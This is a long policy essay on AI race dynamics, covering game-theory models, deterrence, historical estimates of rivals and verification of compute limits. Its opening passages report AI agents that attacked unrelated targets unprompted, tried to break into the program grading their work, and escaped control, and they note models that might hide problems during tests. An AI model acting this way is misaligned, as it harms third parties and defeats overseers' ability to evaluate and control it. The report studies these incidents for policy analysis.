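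Amodei says the agents in the Hugging Face attack acted like a "fanatically devoted collective". Without being asked, they attacked targets unrelated to their task, and they also tried to break into the program that graded their work. The attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage. But Amodei worries that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

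These incidents show that a leading developer was running agents it couldn't reliably control. They are weaker evidence that competition was the cause, since a company with no rivals could also misjudge its own technology. Anthropic faces much the same competition as OpenAI, yet Amodei says its incidents were less severe. He has an interest in saying so, but if he is right, a company's own practices also affect how dangerous its AI is.

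Some of OpenAI's decisions suggest that competition doesn't always override caution. It stopped its biggest training run for a few weeks to improve security and run more tests. In September it paused training again after another escape, then cancelled the release of a new model over safety concerns. Anthropic later delayed its next training run by at least six weeks. Both companies made these decisions while competitors kept releasing models.

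In the Armstrong model, no team slows down once it has made its choice. The pauses fit Fudenberg and Koh's model better, because a company in that model stops if the danger to its own profits becomes large enough. But OpenAI acted after it had found a dangerous ability or after its agents had escaped. Such pauses can limit the damage from a problem that developers notice, but they don't help if the first serious failure is irreversible or if a model hides the problem during tests.

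The pauses also suggest that speed and safety don't always conflict. Parrack argues that failed training runs, forced pauses and the cancelled release delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, so a steadier pace might be no slower overall. If extra precautions took two weeks and prevented a one-in-three chance of an eight-week pause, they would save about five days on average (8/3 − 2 ≈ 0.7 weeks). A company in a hurry should want such precautions even if it isn't worried about catastrophe. The same reasoning doesn't cover precautions against rare disasters, which might delay a company by months with no visible benefit.

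### Pressure from China and from American rivals

Most of the direct pressure on American developers seems to come from other American developers. If a company holds back, its customers, investors and researchers can move to another American company much more easily than to a Chinese one. Amodei also blames "commercial incentives" for a race to the bottom on safety.

In the public-information version of the Armstrong model, the leader's safety depends on *Δ*/*e*, which is how far behind a rival is divided by its enmity. If rivals differ in enmity, the one with the lowest *Δ*/*e* limits how safe the leader can be. An American company one month behind therefore puts as much pressure on the leader as a Chinese company seven months behind with seven times the enmity. The leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so removing China from the race might not make the winner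 much safer.

In this calculation, enmity means how bad Chinese leaders think an American victory would be, and American officials influence that view when they talk about dominance. Chinese developers would have more reason to take risks if they expected the United States to use its lead against their country.

China also has a large indirect effect, because it gives American politicians a reason not to regulate. 80,000 Hours argues that companies can't slow down on their own, so someone has to set rules for all of them at once. Such rules could ease the pressure on American companies to race each other, even if China did nothing. But House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected a legal moratorium because he expected China to overtake the United States. Fear of China, which is many months behind, can therefore prolong a race between American companies that are much closer together.

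If AI takes over more of AI research, each company could have more to lose from pausing first, just as pausing becomes more useful for safety. A company that pauses for a month today falls roughly a month behind. But if a rival's AI could do all of its research, the rival might make several months of progress in that time.

### Would a bid for dominance invite sabotage?

Races between governments bring dangers that races between companies don't. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, name three: the United States could be overtaken, it could end up in a war, or people could lose control of AI. The risk of war comes partly from faster military decisions. In a crisis, leaders might rely on AI systems that misread the situation or that an enemy has manipulated. AI capabilities are also harder to count than missiles, so both sides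 might think they would win a war.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that an attempt to win the AI race outright would provoke an attack. They think superintelligence could give one country lasting power over all others, so a rival that saw this coming would try to disable the project first. It would use covert sabotage if possible, then open cyberattacks, and in the last resort it would bomb data centres.

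They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Each country knows that the other would wreck an all-out attempt at superintelligence, so neither makes one. If this is right, an American sprint would result in damaged data centres or a war rather than a secure lead.

This kind of deterrence is hard to achieve. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), it requires clear limits that the other side can monitor, and the ability and will to sabotage a project. Security also has to be strong enough to keep AI away from terrorists and criminals, but weak enough for a rival government to see what is happening and interfere.

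Critics doubt that governments could meet these conditions. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, argues in *Refining MAIM* that the limits are unclear and hard to monitor, and that sabotage might not stop a rival's progress. Wildeford adds in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a victim might not know who had attacked it. A nuclear missile launch is easier to see and to trace to its source. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that countries would find it harder to observe each other's progress than Hendrycks and his co-authors admit.

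The standoff could also break down over time. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by two of Rendall's co-authors, argues that deterrence has some promise because it slows both sides at once. But better AI could help defenders stop spies and hackers. If covert sabotage and cyberattacks no longer worked, a missile strike would be the only threat left, and deterrence would become dangerously unstable.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that no superpower would stay passive while a rival gained a permanent advantage. They think the impulse to sabotage will exist anyway, and that governments can turn it into something more stable.

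The critics have the better case on whether MAIM would be stable, but their objections don't make a race safer. If China can't tell how close an American project is to superintelligence, it might attack too early, or attack a project that was never a threat. The warning against a bid for dominance therefore holds if a rival is frightened enough to attack, even if deterrence is unreliable.

It is much less certain how frightened China is now. Rendall and colleagues think China doesn't yet appear to be racing for superintelligence. If Chinese leaders don't expect a decisive breakthrough, they have little reason to risk a war over one. That could change if the United States launched a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire human-level AI, as a congressional commission recommended in 2024. Some experts also doubt that AI could defeat nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues cite the political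 scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear arsenals even from superintelligence. But they add that a country which wrongly feared a first strike might still be quick to attack in a crisis.

### The Manhattan Trap

A government has reason to race for superintelligence only if the winner would gain a decisive military advantage and other governments understand this. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts both assumptions but argues against racing, on the grounds that they imply three dangers.

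The first danger is war. If superintelligence would let the United States overcome China's nuclear weapons, China would see an American project as a threat to its survival. It might judge a limited attack less dangerous than waiting. The United States could avoid an attack if China didn't understand the danger, but then there would be no race to win. It could try to keep the project secret, but the enormous data centres it needs would be hard to hide. Or China might hold off because it thought it could win, but then the race would have to be very close, with no time to spare for safety.

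The second danger is loss of control. A system that could defeat the world's armies would be catastrophic if it escaped human control. It would probably have to improve very quickly to gain such an advantage before rivals caught up, and the faster it improved, the less time developers would have to check that their methods of control still worked.

The last danger is to American democracy. Whoever controlled the system would have power over other Americans as well as foreign governments. A company, a project leader or part of the security services could ignore courts and elections, or carry out a coup. A race also encourages secrecy, which would make it harder for the public to object in time.

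Katzke and Futerman conclude that both countries should prefer mutual restraint, as long as each trusts the other enough. They call this a trust dilemma and illustrate it with these payoffs:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 10 for each | United States 0, China 2 |
| **United States races** | United States 2, China 0 | 1 for each |

The United States does better by holding back if China holds back (10 rather than 2) and by racing if China races (1 rather than 0). Let *p* be the probability that China will hold back. Holding back is then worth 10*p* to the United States, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is the better choice if *p* is more than one in nine, so even a little trust that China will hold back would be enough.

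The numbers in the table are the weak point. If winning alone were worth 12 instead of 2, each country would do better by racing, whatever the other did. That would be a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off. Leaders who think superintelligence will be easy to control, and that their rival won't dare to attack, might see the contest this way. Trump, who compares warnings about AI to hoaxes, seems closer to this view than to Katzke and Futerman's. Their argument shows that governments should hold back if they take all three dangers seriously, but not that governments do take them seriously.

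Even a government that takes the dangers seriously may decide to race if it doesn't trust its rival. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers just as bad as losing control, so it has reason to go ahead. If an agreement could reduce that 20% to 5%, holding back would become the better choice. Much therefore depends on whether China would accept limits and whether anyone could verify compliance.

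*The Manhattan Trap* also addresses only one form of the urgency argument, the claim that nothing else will matter if China wins. Katzke and Futerman say that a country can pursue a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence. Someone who wants American companies to sell more AI abroad, or to keep a modest lead in hacking and defence, doesn't have to assume that the winner will dominate the world. But a government may not be able to separate the two goals, since American companies are using the same models and chips to pursue both.

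### Does a large lead make the leader more careful?

Supporters of a fast pace can reply that a big lead is good for safety. A country two years ahead can stop to test its models, while one two weeks ahead may feel it can't. Leopold Aschenbrenner valued a lead partly for this reason, and Anthropic makes a similar case for a lead of 12 to 24 months.

The models partly support this. In the public-information version of the Armstrong model, the further ahead the leader is, the safer it is. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that is pacing itself races to a chosen distance beyond what safety research can handle, then pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up. A lead therefore gives it time to stop, but it may spend part of that time in danger before it does.

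The opposite worry is that leaders use their advantage to go even faster. The experiment offers a hint of this. Players who had just made a safe choice became less likely to take a risk as they got further ahead. Being ahead did not have this effect on players who had just taken a risk, and may even have made them slightly more likely to take another. Race winners also tended to take more risks overall than losers. A company that gets ahead by cutting corners may likewise keep cutting them once it leads.

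The history of the American lead is inconclusive evidence on whether racing makes AI more dangerous. American developers have been about seven months ahead of Chinese ones on average since 2023, but there is little sign that they used this lead to slow down before 2026. Amodei thinks slowing down in 2023 would have achieved little because models were weaker then. Anthropic's delay is an early sign that a leading company may give up some time for safety.

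No single company owns the American lead over China. A company that is seven months ahead of China but only one month ahead of its nearest American competitor would lose its position if it paused for seven months. The country could use more of its lead for safety if its companies slowed down together, but they would need a law or a legally permitted agreement to do so.

A very large lead could also make sabotage more likely. If Katzke and Futerman are right about how rivals would react, a lead long enough for careful testing might also frighten China into attacking. A smaller lead would be less frightening but leave less time for safety work. This conflict is sharpest if superintelligence would be decisive. If AI brings more ordinary advantages, the United States could hold a longer lead without giving China a reason to risk war.

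How a country gets its lead also matters. If American companies widen their lead by skipping tests, they create the danger that the extra time was supposed to reduce. Better protection against theft and distillation could widen the lead without making anyone less careful.

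## Were earlier fears of falling behind a rival correct?

American estimates of a rival's technology have sometimes been much too high and sometimes much too low. When the United States decided to race Germany to an atomic bomb, Germany had no serious project to build one. American intelligence had expected the Soviet Union to have well over a hundred launchers for long-range missiles in 1961, but it had four. But the Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme for years after it had promised to stop, and Americans knew little about it. Japan did try to take the lead in AI in the 1980s, but it failed.

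Four famous cases can show how the estimates went wrong, but not how often such fears are right. To work out how often, a historian would need a list of every time a country feared a rival's technology, including forgotten scares, and every time a rival's success came as a surprise.

### The German atomic bomb

German chemists discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938. Physicists who had fled the Nazis, including Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein, feared that Hitler would get an atomic bomb first. The fear peaked in mid-1942, when Arthur Compton, who led the bomb research in Chicago, warned that Germany might be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American bombs were due. Compton had no intelligence about the German project. He assumed German physicists knew what the Americans knew, and he also wanted his own work to go faster.

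He was roughly right about what the Germans knew but wrong about what they would decide to do. In 1942 the Americans moved from research to production, in what became the Manhattan Project, while the Germans judged that a bomb would take too much effort. By the end of the year, the Germans thought a bomb project was unlikely to succeed, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*.

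By the end of 1943, British intelligence had worked out that a German atomic bomb was unlikely. It could follow the movements of Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading physicist, far too easily for someone working on a secret bomb, and it saw no sign of the factories that a bomb would need. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, agreed in January 1944, but he refused to treat the conclusion as final while any doubt remained.

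In November 1944, eight months before the first American atomic test, the Alsos Mission captured papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany had no atomic weapons. The mission was a team of soldiers and scientists that followed the Allied armies across Europe. Its scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, later called the papers "irrefutable documentary evidence," according to the US Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal*.

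The Manhattan Project continued because its purpose had changed. It began as a way to deter a German bomb and ended with an attack on Japan, which had no bomb. Only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, left Los Alamos when the German threat disappeared. He later wrote that the reason his colleagues gave most often for staying was scientific curiosity.

*Are you really in a race?*, a forum post that applies this history to AI, says that the Manhattan Project was based on a mistake. Washington was wrong about what Germany was doing, but starting the project in 1942 was still reasonable, because nobody there could rule out a Nazi bomb, which would have had terrible consequences. The mistake is a better reason to question why so few people reconsidered in 1944 than to fault the decision to start.

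The project also helped a different rival, the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed the design of the plutonium bomb to Moscow, and the first Soviet bomb, in 1949, was close to a copy. The historian Houghton writes that it came almost four years earlier than American experts had expected, even though American intelligence had assessed the German project correctly only a few years before.

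### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Two months later it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. Americans began to fear a "missile gap" in which the Soviet Union would have enough ICBMs by about 1961 to destroy American bombers on the ground and escape serious retaliation.

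The CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program*, a secret estimate from December 1957, projected that the Soviet Union could have its first ten ICBMs between mid-1958 and mid-1959, and 500 two or at most three years later. The figure of 500 was the estimate's admittedly arbitrary definition of a substantial force. The journalist Fred Kaplan notes in the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy* that the Soviet Union was also supposed to have 500 bombers by 1961, according to an earlier scare about a "bomber gap". The worry shifted to missiles after that gap turned out not to exist.

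Later estimates of how many launchers the Soviet Union would have in 1961 fell quickly:

| Date of estimate | Majority of intelligence agencies | Air Force |
|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 185 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | At least 120 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | About 50 |

The first two rows come from Parkinson and Potter (1975), *Closing the Missile Gap*, a declassified CIA history. The last comes from the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). The true number in mid-1961 was four, so the February 1960 forecast was 35 to 50 times too high. The June 1961 figure, an estimate of what already existed, was at least 12 times too high.

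The CIA's main error was assuming that the Soviet Union would deploy the missile it was testing. That missile, the SS-6, was huge and used fuel that couldn't stay in its tanks for long, so Soviet leaders decided to build only a few and wait for a better one. Analysts kept seeing tests but didn't know about the decision. They did notice that testing was slower than expected. A panel of experts had predicted 30 to 40 tests by the summer of 1959 but found only 25, so it dropped the idea of a crash programme.

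CIA analysts also took Soviet boasts too seriously. When Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev announced in February 1959 that the Soviet Union was mass-producing ICBMs, they accepted it as fact. Khrushchev's son asked him at the time why he exaggerated, and he replied that what mattered was that Americans believed in Soviet power, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. The article also blames confusion between how many missiles the Soviet Union could build and how many it probably would. Public debate often compared the number the Soviets could build with the number the United States actually planned to build.

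The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* calls the estimates of Soviet missile numbers "reasonable, although erroneous". That judgment is fair for 1957 but harder to defend for 1960, when US intelligence had searched for years without finding a single operational site outside the test range.

Satellite photographs did the most to settle the question. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for the CIA and the British, helped by reporting that Khrushchev's great missile force was a bluff. Forecasts improved with better information. The September 1961 estimate predicted 75 to 125 launchers by mid-1963, and there were 91.

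### Politics and the response

John F. Kennedy used the missile gap in his campaigns for the Senate in 1958 and for president in 1960. President Eisenhower had good reason to doubt the gap, but he couldn't explain why without revealing his spy planes and satellites. Day shows in *Of myths and missiles* that the director of the CIA briefed Kennedy on Soviet missiles in July 1960, although people often say Kennedy didn't know the facts either. In October Kennedy was still saying on television that the Soviet Union would be ahead in missiles in the early 1960s.

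That doesn't prove he was lying. As Day points out, nobody could rule out hidden missiles in Siberia until late 1961, and the Air Force insisted they might be there. Kennedy picked the more alarming of two official views, which also helped him win. When his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters soon after the inauguration there was probably no gap, the Republican Party's newspaper called the gap the "grand deception of the 1960 campaign", according to Time's *The Missile Gap Flap*.

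The missile build-up went ahead even after the gap had gone. Eisenhower's administration had planned for 540 Minuteman missiles by mid-1964. In the autumn of 1961, McNamara recommended 1,000 by 1967, plus 656 Polaris missiles on submarines, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VIII*. Kennedy asked him why the country needed so many. The historian Tim Naftali says in the JFK Library discussion that the answer was political, because nobody wanted to be blamed if the Soviet Union started a big programme and pulled ahead a few years later.

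The Soviet Union did build ICBMs very quickly in the late 1960s, and it overtook the United States in number. The nuclear strategist Wohlstetter (1974) complained that the missile gap had created a myth that Americans always overestimate the enemy. He said they had underestimated Soviet deployments for much longer than the three years of the scare. He had a point, though the American build-up may have been one reason for the Soviet one. Naftali also argues that the United States humiliated Khrushchev by publicly exposing his bluff, and that this helped lead to the Cuban Missile Crisis.

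### Soviet biological weapons

The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969. President Richard Nixon's advisers thought the weapons added little for a country that already had nuclear weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention, which banned them worldwide, opened for signature in 1972, and the Soviet Union joined. The treaty had no inspections. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

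The Soviet Union then expanded its programme. From the early 1970s it built up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially made vaccines and other medicines. Biopreparat and military laboratories together employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox.

American officials suspected that the Soviet Union had a biological weapons programme but had little proof. In April 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat, and some respected American scientists found that plausible. Western governments understood the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

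Of the four cases, this one gives the strongest support to people who distrust an agreement with China. The United States stopped, and the Soviet Union promised to stop but used the promise as cover to continue for about two decades. It did so partly out of fear. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy director, later said he had believed the Americans were cheating too, until he visited their old weapons sites in December 1991 and found them abandoned.

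But the cheating didn't give the Soviet Union a decisive advantage. It never used the weapons against the United States, whose nuclear forces would have made such an attack suicidal. The people known to have died in the Sverdlovsk leak were Soviet citizens. A secret American programme to match it would have added dangerous laboratories without making Americans much safer. A hidden AI project could be more serious if it produced something nuclear weapons couldn't deter.

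### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In 1982 the Japanese government began a ten-year project to build "fifth generation" computers, which would reason, translate languages and understand speech. It planned to use many processors at once and a style of programming based on formal logic.

Americans had reason to fear falling behind Japan. Japanese companies had already beaten American ones in televisions and were doing the same in memory chips, with government help. In a widely read 1983 book, *The Fifth Generation*, the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned that Japan could dominate the computer industry through AI and called for a national American effort.

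The Pentagon's research agency started the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about $1 billion over a decade on AI and fast computers. American companies formed a joint research group in Texas under Bobby Inman, a retired admiral who had been deputy director of the CIA. In 1984 Congress reduced the antitrust risks of such joint research.

The Japanese project ended in 1992 after spending about $400 million. Its researchers had built working parallel machines, but hardly anyone wanted to buy them. Ordinary computers had improved so fast that special hardware for logic wasn't worth the money, and AI research was moving away from hand-written rules towards systems that learn from data. The government ended up giving the software away.

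Unlike the Germans in 1942, the Japanese were racing, and they said so. Americans wrongly assumed that Japan's success in making memory chips would carry over to a research problem that nobody knew how to solve. The American programme was an overreaction, but it did little harm. It missed its most ambitious goals too, but it paid for useful work on parallel computing and early self-driving vehicles.

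### Estimating a rival

In the first two cases, analysts struggled to interpret a lack of evidence. The Air Force argued that missiles could be hidden wherever the spy planes hadn't flown. But a big programme is hard to miss completely. If the Soviet Union had built 160 launchers in 20 groups of eight, and American planes had photographed a random quarter of the likely territory, the chance of missing every group would have been about 0.3% (0.75²⁰). The real chance was higher, because neither the sites nor the flights were random. Even so, finding nothing should have counted for more than it did. CIA analysts partly recognised this. They calculated that a force of 500 missiles might need up to 500,000 construction workers, and couldn't explain why they saw no trace of them.

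The same reasoning would have failed for biological weapons, because a tank that grows anthrax looks much like one that makes vaccine. AI has features of both, since satellites can detect a large data centre but can't show what its chips are doing. This is a central problem in verifying any agreement.

An estimator's interests are a poor guide to whether the estimate is right. The Air Force gave the highest estimates of Soviet missiles and stood to gain American missiles. The Army and Navy gave the lowest estimates, which were the closest to the truth. According to Kaplan, few people listened to them because they were competing with the Air Force for money. Almost everyone who estimates China's position in AI also has something to sell or a policy to defend, so the only way to judge their estimates is to check the evidence.

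The Manhattan Project and the Minuteman programme both continued after the fears that had justified them had passed. By then they had budgets, staff and other purposes. If the United States speeds up AI because of China, it would help to decide in advance what evidence about China would be a reason to slow down again.

### How AI differs

Roosevelt could have ended the Manhattan Project with an order. But private companies build frontier AI, mostly to sell it, and would keep competing with each other even if China gave up. Showing that the Chinese threat was exaggerated might therefore slow American AI much less than people expect.

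Copying AI is also much faster than copying the atomic bomb was. The Soviet Union needed four years, a spy and an enormous industrial effort to reproduce the American bomb. Chinese developers can learn from a new American model within months by using it. Racing against a rival that isn't racing could therefore speed up the rival's progress.

Racing by mistake is more dangerous with AI than it was with missiles, because people might lose control of AI. The extra Minuteman missiles were expensive, but they couldn't launch without an order. In *ai as a trojan horse race*, worldspiritsockpuppet compares AI developers to cities that each hurry to drag a wooden horse through their own gates before their enemies can, without knowing whether it holds treasure or enemy agents. If the horse may hold enemy agents, a rival city's hurry to bring one in is a much weaker reason to do the same.

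Chinese AI models are easier to judge than Soviet missiles were, because anyone can test a Chinese open-weight model on the day it comes out. Current estimates put the best Chinese models three to nine months behind. An error as large as the one in 1960 is hard to imagine for models that people can use, but easier to imagine for models that Chinese companies keep private and for the Chinese government's plans. The Americans' worst mistakes in 1942 and 1960 were about what a rival had decided to build, which benchmarks don't measure.

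## Would China agree to limits on AI, and could they be checked?

The Chinese government would probably accept narrow limits on AI, such as a ban on using it to make biological weapons. It is much less likely to accept a cap on developing the most advanced AI if it would keep China behind the United States. Inspectors could detect most very large training runs if both countries let them in, but smaller secret projects would be hard to find. By early December 2026 the two governments had agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but not to slow down.

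### What the Chinese government says it wants

Beijing's most detailed plan for AI, the AI Plus programme, is about using the technology. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, set targets for adoption of AI agents and smart devices to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The targets do not include building the world's most capable model.

Xi Jinping also tends to emphasise using AI. In April 2025 he told the Politburo, the Communist Party's senior leadership, that Chinese AI should concentrate on applications and that the country needed early warning and emergency systems for AI's risks. Abroad, he presents China as the country that shares AI. "AI development should not be a solo performance by a single country," he said in Shanghai in July 2026, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). That month China launched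 the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy, as Roytburg reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026). Sharing also benefits Chinese companies, which gain users and influence when poorer countries adopt their open-weight models.

Some of those companies have bolder aims than the government. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said his goal is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of the mental work people can. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that his company was working towards superintelligence.

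China already has more binding national rules on AI than the United States. Since 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment before they offer a chatbot to the Chinese public. The rules deal mostly with what the chatbot may say, including about politics. A national safety framework from September 2025 warns that AI could escape human control, but companies don't have to follow it, and Chinese officials have done little to make developers guard against that danger.

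### Is Beijing racing for superintelligence?

People who think China wants to build superintelligence first can point to its 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. In April 2023 the Politburo also told officials to take "general artificial intelligence" seriously, though the Chinese phrase can mean either general-purpose or human-level AI. The Chinese army buys commercial models, and the party can direct a private company far more easily than the White House can. A government that wanted superintelligence first would also have good reason to keep quiet about it.

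Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge University, argues the opposite in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). He finds little evidence that the Chinese government is trying to reach superintelligence first and use it to dominate other countries. He says the idea of such a race comes mainly from American companies and commentators, and that it helps the companies argue against regulation. He considers the idea dangerous because China could start racing if the United States behaves as though the winner will dominate the world.

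China's spending partly supports his view. The national AI investment fund that Beijing set up in January 2025 had about $8 billion, much less than a large American technology company spends on data centres in a year. But that figure leaves out money from local governments, state banks and the companies themselves.

China's behaviour over chips is more revealing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that there had been a "paucity of orders" for Nvidia's H200 as the Chinese tried to build their own chip industry, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China might accept a shortage to become independent if it expected the AI contest to last into the 2030s, but it would want every chip it could get now if it expected a decisive breakthrough within a year or two.

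However, Roytburg reports that looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests in September. Chinese companies also seem keen to buy. Alibaba and ByteDance sent Washington comments through Nvidia on the conditions for H200 sales, according to Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026). The companies may want chips more urgently than their government does.

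The Chinese government probably isn't racing for superintelligence today, but some Chinese companies would like to build it, and the government could change its mind quickly. It would help if American analysts decided what would count as signs of such a change, such as an order to pool the country's chips in one project or a sudden end to open-weight releases, though companies might also end those releases to make more money.

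Even if Ó hÉigeartaigh is right, Beijing might not accept American proposals. A government with no plan to build superintelligence loses little by promising not to, but it could lose a lot from a cap on computing power that also slowed the use of AI in factories and hospitals under AI Plus. The details of a limit therefore matter as much as China's general attitude to the race.

### When racing is the better choice

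Game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others decide, can show why two governments might race even if both would rather not. Suppose at first that neither government expects AI to escape control. If both hold back, each country gets a benefit worth 6. If only one races, it gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, which is worth 5 on average.

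| No danger of losing control | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 6 for each | United States 0, China 10 |
| **United States races** | United States 10, China 0 | 5 for each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. The United States does better by racing whether China holds back (10 rather than 6) or races (5 rather than 0). The same is true for China, so both race and get 5 each, when they could have had 6 each by holding back. Trust doesn't help, because each side would race even if it were certain that the other would hold back.

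Now suppose that both governments think any race has a 40% chance of ending in a loss of control, which would leave each country with −10, whoever caused it. A country that races alone can then expect 2 (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10), and the country that holds back can expect −4 (0.6 × 0 − 0.4 × 10). If both race, each can expect −1 (0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 10).

| 40% danger of losing control | China holds back | China races |
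|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 6 for each | United States −4, China 2 |
| **United States races** | United States 2, China −4 | −1 for each |

This is a stag hunt, which *The Manhattan Trap* calls a trust dilemma. The term "stag hunt" comes from a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a hare. Each country now does better to hold back if the other does (a payoff of 6 rather than 2), but if one races, the other does better to race too (−1 rather than −4).

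The numbers are invented, but they show which beliefs matter. If *p* is the chance of losing control, racing alone is worth 10 − 20*p*, and this falls below 6 when *p* is more than 20%. Other beliefs move that threshold a long way:

| What a government believes | Danger above which it prefers mutual restraint to racing alone |
|---|---|
| The original numbers | 20% |
| Winning alone brings lasting dominance (worth 30, not 10) | 60% |
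| An agreement would keep its own country behind (restraint worth 3, not 6) | 35% |
| Losing control could destroy the country (costs 100, not 10) | About 4% |

American officials who say that nothing else will matter if China wins are in effect placing a higher value on winning, which makes restraint harder to justify. For a researcher who thinks losing control of AI could kill everyone, even a small chance of that is enough to prefer restraint.

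The stag hunt applies only if both governments are worried. If the United States sees a 40% chance of disaster and China sees none, China will race, and the United States will then race too. Xi regularly says that AI must stay under human control, while President Donald Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in November that AI was "almost completely good". Neither remark shows how likely the speaker thinks a disaster is.

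In a stag hunt, each side also needs some confidence that the other will hold back. If the danger is 40%, holding back is the better choice when the other country is more than 43% likely to do the same. If the danger is 25%, that likelihood has to be above 79%. Inspections can provide some of that confidence.

Verification can help in a prisoner's dilemma too, because a country that catches a cheat early can start racing itself. If there is no danger of losing control of AI, secret racing stops being worthwhile when the chance of early discovery is above 80%. If both governments see a 10% danger of losing control, a 44% chance of early discovery is enough. Verification can therefore miss some cheating and still work, and it needs to catch less when leaders are more afraid of AI itself.

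### What an agreement could limit

A treaty needs a measurable limit, and most proposals limit the amount of computation used to train a model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, would ban training above a certain size and have an international technical body check compliance. According to the draft, such a ban could be enforced by making sure either that nobody has the chips or that nobody misuses them. It calls for monitoring how people use the chips, so that existing services such as ChatGPT can keep running.

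Limits on what AI can do would address the danger more directly, but inspectors would need access to each model to test it. Dario Amodei's waiting period before a company uses a new model for research would be even harder to check from outside. A company could finish a model in secret and start the waiting period late, so somebody would have to watch from inside the company.

### Counting chips and data centres

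Inspectors would start with the chip factories. Almost all advanced American-designed chips come from one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, so its records could show how many exist, and sales records could show where they went. Huawei's chips come from factories in China, so the United States would need Chinese records and inspections to count them. As China makes more of its own chips, counting them will become harder for outsiders.

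Millions of chips are already in use, and most can't report their location. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends that governments start tracking them now and require large computing companies to report where their data centres are. It also suggests that owners of a few chips, such as universities, move them into large data centres so that inspectors have fewer places to visit, but notes that this may not be politically possible.

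American controls on chip sales to China show that governments are far from being able to count chips reliably. Khaleej Times reports that a Chinese university with close ties to the army bought H200 chips in October 2026 despite being on an American export blacklist.

Large data centres are easier to find because they need so much power. An Nvidia H100 chip uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 100,000 of them need about 140 megawatts. That is more than the average demand of 100,000 American homes. Satellites can see the buildings, substations and cooling equipment. Epoch AI already uses satellite images to estimate the size of frontier data centres, and *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification and enforcement methods, cites Epoch's data.

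A chip can also help prove its location. A trusted computer sends it a coded message and measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip in Shanghai can't answer a computer in Singapore, 3,800 kilometres away, in less than 38 milliseconds. If the reply takes five milliseconds, the chip must be within 500 kilometres of the computer. The owner can delay the reply but can't make it arrive sooner. The check works only if the chip's code stays secret, because anyone who copied it could answer from somewhere else. Nvidia's new tracking software shows that location checks are becoming practical for businesses, although nobody has tested them against a determined government.

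### Checking how people use the chips

Operators could run illegal training in a legal data centre, so inspectors would also have to know what its chips were doing. Training a large model usually requires thousands of chips to exchange huge amounts of data, while answering customers' questions requires them to exchange much less. The draft treaty would let the technical body restrict the connections between chips, which would make large-scale training impractical but leave most services working. Inspectors could also measure a building's power use, heat and network traffic.

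Reinforcement learning makes limits on training harder to check, because a model producing attempts at a task looks much like one serving customers. Developers can also spread those attempts over many data centres. A restriction that would have worked well for the training methods of 2023 might therefore miss much of the training in 2026.

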